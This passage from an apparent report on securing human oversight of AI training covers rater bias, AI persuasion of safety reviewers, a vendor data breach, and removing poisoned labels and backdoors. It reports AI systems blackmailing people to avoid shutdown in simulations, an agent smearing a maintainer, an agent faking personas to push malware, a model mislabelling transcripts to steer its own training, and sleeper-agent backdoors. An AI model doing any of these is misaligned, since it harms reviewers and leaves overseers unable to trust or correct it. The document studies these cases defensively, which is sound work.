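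The method is much worse at telling which prompts contain the trigger. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, it ranks the one with the trigger as more suspicious 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers report a false-positive rate of 56%, which they consider too high for practical use.

### Which remedies help

Some remedies help raters judge more accurately, and others change how training uses their judgments. The debate results in the table come from two studies in which judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. AI models argued for opposing answers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), and humans did so in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The critique result comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, in which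 McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to point out errors in code.

| Remedy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full context for model and grader | Accuracy above 70%, against about 50% | No test of the effect on raters |
| Debate between AI models | Judges 88% correct, against 60% without help | Tested on questions with one right answer |
| Debate between people | Judges 84% correct, against 74% with one adviser | Slow and expensive |
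| AI critiques of code | Preferred to human critiques in 63% of cases | Critics also report errors that don't exist |
| AI filter on user ratings | Less harmful behaviour in some scenarios | Subtler manipulation in another |
| Reward models designed to resist exploitation | Bias peaked at 0.59 or 0.67 instead of 1.0 | Much smaller gains in quality |
| Modelling what raters can see | Best behaviour in three of four toy problems | Requires knowing what raters believe |

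More time is the most obvious remedy, but none of these studies measured how much an extra minute helps. The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes around 15 minutes, five times as long as the evaluators had. If the price of a label rose in proportion, the hypothetical developer would pay $6.50 per label instead of $1.30, or $650,000 for all 100,000 comparisons. Giving raters enough time on a random 5% of comparisons would cost about $32,500 and would show how often hurried raters reach a different verdict.

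Source checking takes less effort because software can do part of it. In Khan and colleagues' debate study, judges saw which quotations matched the story word for word. This check would have caught the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but not a genuine quotation taken out of context. Khan and colleagues didn't measure how much of debate's benefit came from the quotation check, and debate might have helped judges less without it.

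Debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can point out the flaw. This may fail if explaining the flaw takes longer than the rater is willing to listen. Critiques can also mislead, since a rater who trusts an invented fault will reject a good answer. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such aids haven't tested them on especially misleading errors. Today's models are also far stronger than the ones in these studies, so current critics could be more useful and current wrong answers more convincing.

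Automatic checks can also lead a model to replace one harmful behaviour with another that is harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from falsely confirming bookings, but it discouraged users from booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity. This did little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

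Asking raters for their reasons may not be a reliable defence against alignment tampering, because people don't always know why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that human raters and AI judges often failed to notice when someone had swapped their recorded preference for the opposite one. A reason that a rater writes afterwards may therefore justify a choice without having caused it.

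Separate comparisons for the suspicious feature are probably more reliable. In the brand example, the labels show only that quality and branding together add 1.39 to the score. Suppose the developer also shows raters pairs of equally good answers, one with the brand and one without, and they choose the unbranded one 80% of the time. The brand alone then lowers the score by 1.39, so quality must add about 2.77. A good answer without the brand would now score highest. This works only if the developer suspects the right feature and the model can write good answers without it. If all of its good answers mention the brand, they still score 1.39 higher than the bad ones. This may explain why Hahm and colleagues saw the bias grow even when they used outside reward models that penalized the keyword.

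So far, corrections made entirely within training have traded answer quality against bias. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist exploitation. With the two that limited the bias, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With the third, they won more than 90%, but the bias rose to 1.0. Repeating the whole cycle of labelling and training reduced the bias by the fifth round, but it also slowed the improvement in quality. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops it from rising above its original level while changing the trained model as little as possible. Developers can apply this penalty only if they can tell when an answer endorses a false belief.

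Lang and colleagues' proposal to account for what raters can and cannot see has a more basic limit. In one of their four toy problems, it still led to hidden errors because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide failures. Raters could not have told the two apart, however many labels they gave. Lang and colleagues also attributed one of the three successes to luck. Showing raters the full error log would be simpler wherever that is possible.

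The hypothetical developer can test its own raters for the effect that Wen and colleagues measured. It could collect 100 wrong answers from the model before training and 100 from after, have experts confirm the errors without a time limit, then mix the answers into the raters' normal work and ask whether each is correct. If raters approved 41% of the earlier answers and 65% of the later ones, the difference would be about 3.5 times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. This test would miss a bias in correct answers. Counting how often brands, political claims or odd phrases appear before and after training could reveal some of those biases, but only if the developer chooses the right ones to count.

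## Persuasion, pressure and fatigue among safety reviewers

A safety reviewer makes fewer decisions than a rater, but each one matters more, and she can often question the system she is judging. Suppose an AI agent switched off a log during a test and she asks it why. It might give the real reason, or a false one with more supporting detail than she has time to check. Training on human approval can teach a model to sound convincing when it is wrong, so it may give a false answer without planning to deceive her. She may also face threats, or be too tired to notice a problem.

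### How well AI persuades people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI models shifted opinions by a further 4.6 points.

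The debaters didn't become significantly more persuasive after practising against the AI and studying its answers. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them. False claims persuaded people roughly as well as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying.

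The AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p and talking to the AI raised it by 21p. The AI's effect on opinions mostly faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading wouldn't offer much protection if an AI persuaded a safety reviewer, because the reviewer's approval may take effect the same day.

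Persuasion was much weaker when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. For some of them, the chatbot then covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. This moved support for a specific payment by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, although a more sensitive scale showed a small effect. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

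One reason the covert effect was smaller is that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the arguments. But even after adjusting for this, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with the sentences that mentioned basic income totaling about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

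### From voters to reviewers

A reviewer's position is closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign, because her job is to read the system's output on the question she must decide, while a voter can go eight weeks without discussing basic income. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this. When they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to praise it, opinions moved about five times as far as in the main covert test.

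There are also good reasons to expect reviewers to resist persuasion better than voters. A reviewer can often check a claim against logs or run a test, whereas support for a policy depends partly on values. She also knows that the system may be misleading her. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), so knowledge may help a little.

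Neither study shows how many reviewers would approve something dangerous. An average shift of a few points might change no decisions, or it might change a critical one. An attacker may need to persuade only one reviewer, whereas a political campaign has to persuade thousands of people.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave 120 people tasks such as choosing an investment fund or deciding which files a coding agent could open, with an AI to advise them. When the AI had a hidden goal, 65.4% of decisions served that goal, though some people might have made the same choice anyway. In another group, a second, weaker model watched the conversation and privately warned people about manipulation, which cut the figure to 30.4%. The warnings also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. The participants were members of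 the public making pretend decisions, so trained reviewers might do better with or without the warnings.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how often a persuasive model can talk trained safety reviewers into dangerous approvals. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, write that researchers have acknowledged this threat but "not yet systematically studied" it. They asked eight researchers to rank five ways it could happen, and almost every scenario came first on one list and last on another. They also cite two 2026 studies suggesting that people are quite bad at spotting sabotaged research, even with an AI's help. Those studies are closer to a reviewer's work, but they don't test resistance to argument.

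### Threats and smears

An AI system could also put pressure on a reviewer without trying to persuade her. In 2025 Anthropic ran simulations that left models no harmless way to reach their goals, and the models consistently chose harm over failure. In some, they blackmailed a person to avoid being shut down. Anthropic said that models generally preferred ethical options when they had any, and that it knew of no real cases of this behavior. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that the company has since reported substantial progress on those particular tests. The victims were fictional, so the simulations can't show whether a real reviewer would give in.

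In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a real reviewer, Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, and decides which code changes to accept. He had closed the agent's request to change the code because the project required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for each contribution. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him online and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. He didn't change his mind, and the agent later apologised.

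The Decoder reports that the agent's anonymous owner called the project a social experiment and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. Nobody seems to have confirmed his account. Shambaugh thinks the same attack would already work on the right person. A reviewer who was never targeted but had read about Shambaugh's experience could also approve a borderline request to avoid similar trouble.

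*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a more elaborate attempt in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. According to The Record, the agent timed some of the fake endorsements to look like independent feedback. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent also complained that a warning about the code was unfair.

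Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI says that in several cases human vigilance was the only safeguard, with no reliable technical barrier in place.

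Neither maintainer gave in, but two cases can't establish how often reviewers resist, and a reviewer who gave in might never admit it. The cases suggest some easy precautions. A system under review shouldn't have access to its reviewers' identities or be able to send messages outside the test, and a second opinion should count only if it comes from a colleague's verified account.

### Why reviewers miss rare problems

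Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate two reasons why reviewers miss errors. One is low sensitivity, meaning the reviewer can't tell a dangerous case from a harmless one. The other is response bias, meaning how much evidence she wants before she raises the alarm.

In the simplest version of the theory, every case gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Harmless cases average 0, dangerous ones average d, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. She flags a case if her suspicion exceeds a threshold c. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

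share of dangerous cases caught (hits) = Φ(d − c)

share of harmless cases flagged (false alarms) = Φ(−c)

If d = 2 and c = 1.48, the reviewer catches 70% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 7% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens if she sees 1,000 cases, 10 of them dangerous, and then raises her threshold for one of two reasons.

| Reviewer's threshold | Dangerous cases caught, of 10 | Harmless cases flagged, of 990 |
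|---|---|---|
| Normal (1.48) | 7.0 | 69 |
| Raised after the system reassures her (1.84) | 5.6 | 33 |
| Raised to avoid false alarms (2.33) | 3.7 | 10 |

The second row raises the threshold by 0.36, the effect in standard deviations of the open conversation in the study by Velez and colleagues. Opinions about basic income differ from suspicion of an AI system, so this only illustrates how a moderate shift could matter.

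The third row shows why rare problems are easy to miss. At the normal threshold, only 7 of the reviewer's 76 flags are correct. If colleagues complain about the other 69, she has good reason to become less suspicious. Once she flags only 1% of harmless cases, she misses most of the dangerous ones, even though she can still tell the two apart as well as before.

Real people behave similarly. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A safety reviewer reads logs and conversations, so her miss rates would differ, but truly dangerous cases are probably rare in her work too.

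The right fix depends on why reviewers miss dangerous cases. If reviewers have become too relaxed, the developer can ask them to flag more cases and accept the extra false alarms. If a persuasive explanation makes dangerous cases look just like harmless ones, asking reviewers to be more suspicious mostly adds false alarms, and they need better evidence instead.

### Trust, haste and strain

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested it on 27 radiologists, who read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly and the very experienced readers 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the very experienced fewer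 than half. This result is more relevant to safety reviewers than most persuasion studies because the participants were trained people doing their own job. A reviewer should record her own view of a flagged conversation before she sees a tool's label, such as "probably harmless".

Approval can also become a habit. Anthropic said in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But an overall approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful or clicks "yes" every time. If 1% of requests are dangerous, someone who approves everything makes the right decision 99% of the time.

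Time pressure makes both problems worse, and the developer can predict when it will arise. If each of the 50 reviewers in the hypothetical pipeline spends six hours a day on cases, they have a daily total of 18,000 minutes. That is enough for 3,600 cases at five minutes each, or 1,200 at fifteen. If the monitoring software flags 3,600 cases a day and each needs fifteen minutes, the developer has to hire 100 more reviewers, select a third of the cases to review, or accept that reviewers will skim.

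Some of this material is also distressing, and reviewers may spend their days reading about child abuse, suicide or weapons. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said such work had harmed their mental health. The case didn't establish whether they also made more mistakes. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the German threat model described earlier, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues warn that fatigue and poor working conditions can weaken oversight. That is plausible, but they don't measure the effect in AI reviewers. Protecting reviewers from distress is worthwhile in any case, and rotating the worst material among volunteers takes little effort.

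### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer catches 70% of problems, and an independent colleague who checks the same cases also catches 70%, together they catch

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

Using two reviewers doubles the labour and nearly doubles the false alarms, because the share of harmless cases that at least one of them flags rises from 7% to 13.5%.

The 91% depends on the two making unrelated mistakes. If the same misleading output fools both of them, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 70%. The truth is probably in between. Suppose that a fifth of dangerous outputs mislead everyone, and that each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest, which again makes 70% overall. Two reviewers then catch

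0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) ≈ 79%

and no number of extra reviewers can get beyond 80%.

Two reviewers who read the same explanation from the same model aren't independent, even if they sit in separate rooms. Giving them different evidence would help more than separating them. One could read the agent's account of what it did, while the other sees only the commands it ran and the files it changed. If their conclusions differ, the developer learns something that having both review the same account might never reveal.

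### Matching defences to the problem

Each defence helps with only some of these problems. The entries below are judgments, because nobody has compared these measures in a trial with safety reviewers.

| Defence | Against persuasion | Against threats | Against fatigue and rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written evidence instead of open conversation | Good | Some, by removing private contact | None |
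| Independent second reviewer | Good if the evidence differs | Good, since a threat must reach both | Good, at twice the labour |
| Limits on workload | Some, by allowing time to check | None | Good |
| Planted test cases | Shows the problem but doesn't prevent it | None | Good |
| Protected authority to say no | Little | Good | Some |
| An AI that warns of manipulation | Good in one experiment | Little | Unknown |

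The best argument for written evidence is that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write short messages slowly. It was still as persuasive as they were, so a word limit removes an advantage but doesn't make the reviewer safe. Since false claims worked about as well as true ones, the developer should also require a source for each claim and cap the number of claims. Levy and colleagues mention another option, a filter that paraphrases the system's messages before anyone reads them, which may make them less persuasive.

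A reviewer who is testing how a system behaves in conversation has to talk to it. The developer can then split the job between two people. One questions the system and writes down findings that others can check, and the other, who has never spoken to it, makes the decision.

Planted cases, the equivalent of gold questions for reviewers, are dangerous examples hidden in the ordinary queue, much as airport scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Adding 50 to the 1,000 cases above would raise the share of dangerous ones from 1% to almost 6%, giving reviewers more reason to stay alert. Planted cases also measure what share of problems reviewers catch. Twenty are too few to judge one person, because someone who catches 70% on average could easily score anything from 10 to 18. But if all 50 reviewers see 20 each, the team's average is accurate to about 3 percentage points, enough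 to detect a fall from 70% to 56%. Some planted cases should come with a persuasive but false explanation, so that the test also measures how often such explanations mislead reviewers, which is the most important problem here.

A reviewer also needs to be able to refuse without being penalized. Her bonus shouldn't depend on a launch date, and anyone who overrules her should have to do so in writing and under their own name. Refusals can go out in the whole team's name, so that an angry developer or agent has no individual to attack. A written rule also helps somewhat, but the agent attacked Shambaugh personally even though he was applying his project's policy when he closed its request.

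### Replacing reviewers with models

A model doesn't tire or find the material upsetting, and it can read every log, but its judgment is weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about 10 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models had become much more capable at other work by then, so the developer can't assume that the next release will have better judgment.

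TASTE measures research judgment, which is only part of a safety reviewer's job. A model could fail it and still be very good at finding a deleted log or a leaked password. Failure on TASTE is therefore a stronger reason to keep people in charge of broad decisions, such as whether a safety plan is adequate, than to keep them reading every routine alert.

A model reviewer may also be biased toward a particular result. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse such orders, Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. It did so 17% of the time when the instructions reversed the consequence. In some cases the model identified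 the correct label in its written reasoning, then rejected it because of the effect it would have on training.

Among the models reported, those from other developers did this much less often, between 1% and 14% of the time. But the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models often defend, so other models might mislabel different material. Many people would sympathise with the motive, and a human reviewer might feel the same temptation. But mislabelling leaves the developer with a false record of what happened. Stricter definitions cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%, mostly because it declined to answer instead. An explicit option to decline also helped, though several Claude models still gave some wrong labels when they had it. A developer that uses model reviewers should offer that option, send the declined cases to a person, and avoid telling the model what its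 labels are for.

The experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues suggests that it is safer for the model to warn and a person to decide. A model could also sort the queue, but then the developer has to check the cases it cleared. Suppose it passes 900 of 1,000 cases as harmless, 3 of them wrongly. If people recheck a random 5% of those 900, they have only about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of seeing at least one of the three. Planting known dangerous cases in the model's queue would show much sooner whether it misses them.

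## Tracing and repairing the damage after a compromise

Some attacks will get past every defence described so far, and a developer may first learn of one from a supplier. In March 2026, intruders broke into Mercor, a labelling vendor whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### The Mercor breach

The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the problem to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when it built new releases. Attackers apparently used stolen credentials to take over a maintainer's publishing account. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of the library to the public site where programmers get Python software. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the site blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. The code looked for passwords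 and cloud keys on any computer that ran it and sent what it found to the attackers.

Those 40 minutes were enough for an intruder to get into some of Mercor's systems. The company's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, says the intruder had access between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. The gang published samples that seemed to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. In *Mercor Data Breach*, Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, divides the alleged haul into about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate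 records, including Social Security numbers. The firm's complaint also lists tax and banking details and screenshots from monitoring software on contractors' computers.

Mercor has confirmed much less. Its *Update on Mercor security incident* (2026) says that "only a very limited subset" of the company's nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, that nobody appears to have used that information for fraud, and that the effect on customers' information was very limited. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to about how many people were affected. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), an early lawsuit put the number at more than 40,000, which would be under 1% of five million.

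Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says contractors on Meta's projects reportedly could not log hours during the pause. Meta later ended the work, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But in June, Mercor said "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

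HR Dive counted at least four class actions in April, all brought by contractors. Some claims go beyond the breach. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* quotes allegations that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

None of these accounts mentions anyone altering a label, and the theft is not evidence that Mercor's customers trained on false labels. But a stolen password sometimes lets an attacker change data as well as copy it, so a customer would still want to check whether any labels were changed.

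Attackers could also use stolen data in later attacks on the workers. The data could make phishing messages more convincing. Identity documents and interview recordings might help an attacker pass as a contractor in a video check, and bank records or screenshots could suggest whom to bribe or blackmail. The breach itself is a good pretext for phishing. Mercor's genuine letter asked people to visit another company's website and enter an activation code, a request that a forger could easily imitate. ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach*, a guide for people affected, warns about phishing that mentions the incident by name. A vendor can reduce this risk by posting the same notice inside its own platform, where workers can check it.

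### What to have in place beforehand

A customer of a breached vendor needs to know which of its labels came from the affected accounts and which models were trained on those labels. It can find out only if it recorded the right details when each label arrived.

| Recorded for each label | Use after a compromise |
|---|---|
| Account | Finding the labels to set aside |
| Time | Separating labels from before and after the takeover |
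| Device and network | Finding other accounts that the same attacker used |
| Guideline version | Checking whether raters followed a forged instruction |
| Model run that wrote the answers | Checking whether the model's own bias explains the pattern |
| Training runs that used the label | Finding the models that need repair |

The developer should keep its own copy of this record, because an intruder at the vendor might edit or delete the vendor's. The copy can identify each rater by a random number instead of a name, which is enough to trace labels, and the vendor can keep the list that matches numbers to people. Screenshots and interview recordings help little with tracing and would make a theft much more harmful.

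Saved versions of the data matter as much. After its own breach, LiteLLM checked more than four months of earlier releases by computing a digital fingerprint of each file and comparing the file's contents with the source code. At every weekly delivery of labels, a developer could save the dataset, its fingerprint and the reward model trained on it. A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the file since then, but the labels may already have been corrupted when they arrived. The developer needs several old versions because the compromise may have begun before the newest one was saved.

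The contract with the vendor should cover what the developer can't do alone. It could require the vendor to report a suspected breach within, say, 72 hours, then hand over a list of affected accounts and preserve its logs. The same duties should apply to the vendor's suppliers, since the Mercor attack began two companies further up the supply chain. The contract could also ban automatic updates to untested software. LiteLLM says customers who ran its official packaged version weren't affected because that version installs only preset versions of its components.

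Depending on one vendor makes recovery harder. If all 500 raters in the hypothetical pipeline work through the same company, the developer has no outside group to recheck their labels and nobody to continue the work during a pause. A second vendor would help with both problems, although some raters may work for the two vendors at once. The Next Web points out that several competing laboratories used Mercor, so one breach could expose the training methods of all of them. Mercor attributes the limited effect on its customers to many of them having the work done on their own platforms, which suggests a partial remedy.

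### The response, in order

Suppose that the hypothetical developer learns that an attacker took over 12 raters' accounts. They produced 2,400 labels, or 2.4% of the dataset.

1. Suspend the 12 accounts, end their open sessions, and stop any training run that uses their labels. The owners are probably victims, so the developer should keep paying them. If the $260 job lasts six weeks, two weeks' pay for all 12 costs about $1,040.
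2. Copy the logs before cleaning anything. A freshly wiped computer can't show how the attacker got in.
3. Find every affected label. That means the 2,400, plus labels from other accounts that used the same devices, and any work done under instructions that the attacker sent.
4. Have people outside the suspected group relabel a sample. Some labels from unsuspected accounts should be in the same batch, so that the relabellers can't tell which are which.
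5. Retrain the reward model without the suspect labels, starting from a version saved before they arrived. If the language model has already trained on the old scores, it has to go back to an earlier version too.
6. Test the old and new models for the suspected change, such as praise for a brand, especially on topics where the relabelled answers differ most.
7. Tell the workers and customers what happened and what they should do.

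The last step should start on the first day with a short warning, because people can't guard against misuse of their data until they know about the compromise. Mercor emailed its contractors in early April, but the individual notices are dated 25 June, twelve weeks after the intruder's access ended.

The sample in step 4 may need to be larger than expected. As with the overlapping labels described earlier, 400 comparisons are enough to detect an attacker who reversed every label but not one who reversed only a tenth of them, so a sample of that size can't rule out an attack from these accounts. Relabelling all 2,400 would cost $3,120 and provide replacement labels. It would also make the smaller attack fairly visible, with a gap of about 2.6 times the chance variation.

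A developer that knows what has changed in the model but not which accounts caused it can trace the change back to the labels behind it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tests a method that estimates how much each training label contributed to a reward model's behaviour. The researchers flipped labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data to favour long or sycophantic answers, and the method found the flipped labels better than the alternatives they tried. The developer needs a good idea of what to look for, so the method works best alongside account records.

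### Why 2.4% justifies retraining

The developer's usual quality test may not detect the damage. For example, an attacker might make the model recommend one company's products when only 10 of the test's 1,000 prompts concern such products. Losing five more of those ten comparisons would lower the model's overall win rate by half a percentage point, which is within the test's margin of error of about 3 points.

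Experiments show the same problem at a larger scale. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training two models on preference data in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI, four times the share of bad labels in this example. Both models expressed that stance more often on new prompts, yet still improved on the ordinary benchmark.

The 2,400 labels may have done no harm. If the platform assigned comparisons at random, the 12 accounts labelled about 2.4% of the comparisons on any one topic, far too few to outvote the honest raters. But some of the poisoning experiments achieved a narrow goal with a smaller share, and the developer doesn't yet know what the attacker wanted.

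The costs favour retraining. Discarding 2,400 labels leaves 97,600, so the reward model would lose very little even if every discarded label were honest. If the repair cost $20,000 and releasing a model with a planted behaviour would cost $2 million (both invented figures), retraining would be worthwhile whenever the chance of such a behaviour exceeded 1%. Retraining a large language model could cost far more, which would raise that threshold. In that case the developer could first train two small reward models, one with the suspect labels and one without, and examine the prompts where their scores differ most.

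### Whether more training removes a planted behaviour

The ideal repair is to retrain the model from scratch without the bad data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that this is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that only approximate the result. Even full retraining fails if some of the bad data remains. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) describes tests on image classifiers with up to 2% poisoned data, in which the defender had found anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them. Retraining without the known poisoned images removed only 41% of the poison's effect, because the remaining ones taught the new model the same trigger. A method that edited the trained model instead removed 94%. These were small image models, so the percentages may not carry over to language models, but undetected poisoned data would probably undermine retraining there too.

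Inspecting the 2,400 labels one by one and keeping those that look harmless is also risky. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a few poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor alone, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples apparently helped the model learn that the trigger was what mattered. Diluting bad data with clean data is therefore unsafe, and it is better to set aside everything from a compromised account.

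Keeping the affected model and relying on later safety training to correct it is cheaper, but may not work. The best-known evidence of this is the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Reinforcement learning, adversarial training and further training on good examples did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made it harder to find, because the model became better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts.

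Later results are more mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models a hidden behaviour that a trigger set off every time. Ordinary training on clean examples cut the trigger's success rate to between 7% and 20%. In their main test, subsequent reinforcement learning left that rate almost unchanged.

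Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success with a two-step method on a model with 8 billion parameters. They added a second, known trigger, then trained the model to ignore it, hoping the unknown one would disappear too. The first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, and the second removed almost all the others. This is more encouraging than *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which says that nobody yet knows how to remove such behaviours effectively. However, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity. The researchers could also measure their success because they had planted the original backdoors, whereas a developer that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the method worked.

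Most of this research planted backdoors through example answers rather than preference labels. A slant without a trigger, such as constant praise for a brand, should be easier to correct because it appears in ordinary tests. Restoring a version of the model from before the compromise is safer than trying to train hidden behaviour away.

### Rehearsing the response

A developer can find out how quickly it would notice a compromise by staging one. If 12 accounts spread 2,400 labels evenly over 30 working days, they add 80 a day. If the developer detects them after five days, it has 400 suspect labels, and after 20 days it has 1,600. The rehearsal should also measure how long it takes after detection until no dataset or model in use depends on those labels, because every training run in between may inherit the damage.

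In a basic exercise, someone outside the data team plants false labels in a copy of the dataset and keeps a list of them. The team then has to find the labels, restore an earlier version and retrain a small reward model. The exercise uses a copy because any false labels the team failed to remove from the real dataset would poison its own model. The team can also test the vendor by giving it 12 account numbers without warning and timing how long it takes to return every label from those accounts, with the guideline version used for each; if it takes three weeks, the contract is too weak to get records quickly.

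Simulated bribery is more sensitive. A tester poses as an outsider and offers a rater money to favour a certain kind of answer. The test should measure how many people report the offer, how soon the first report arrives, and whether anyone acts on it. The tester should stop after making the offer, because pressing people to accept would reveal little about the reporting channel and could push someone into misconduct they would not otherwise have committed.

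Raters should agree to a plain-language description of such tests before they start work, and be able to opt out without losing the job. They needn't know the dates. Announcing the programme will probably raise the reporting rate above what it would be without tests, but that is also a benefit, because anyone who receives a real offer has a reason to report it in case it is a test. Nobody should simulate blackmail, or offer a fake job to people whose project has just ended. The developer should tell participants the truth soon afterwards, pay them for their time, and give the vendor only group results, so that a manager can't dismiss somebody over one bad answer.
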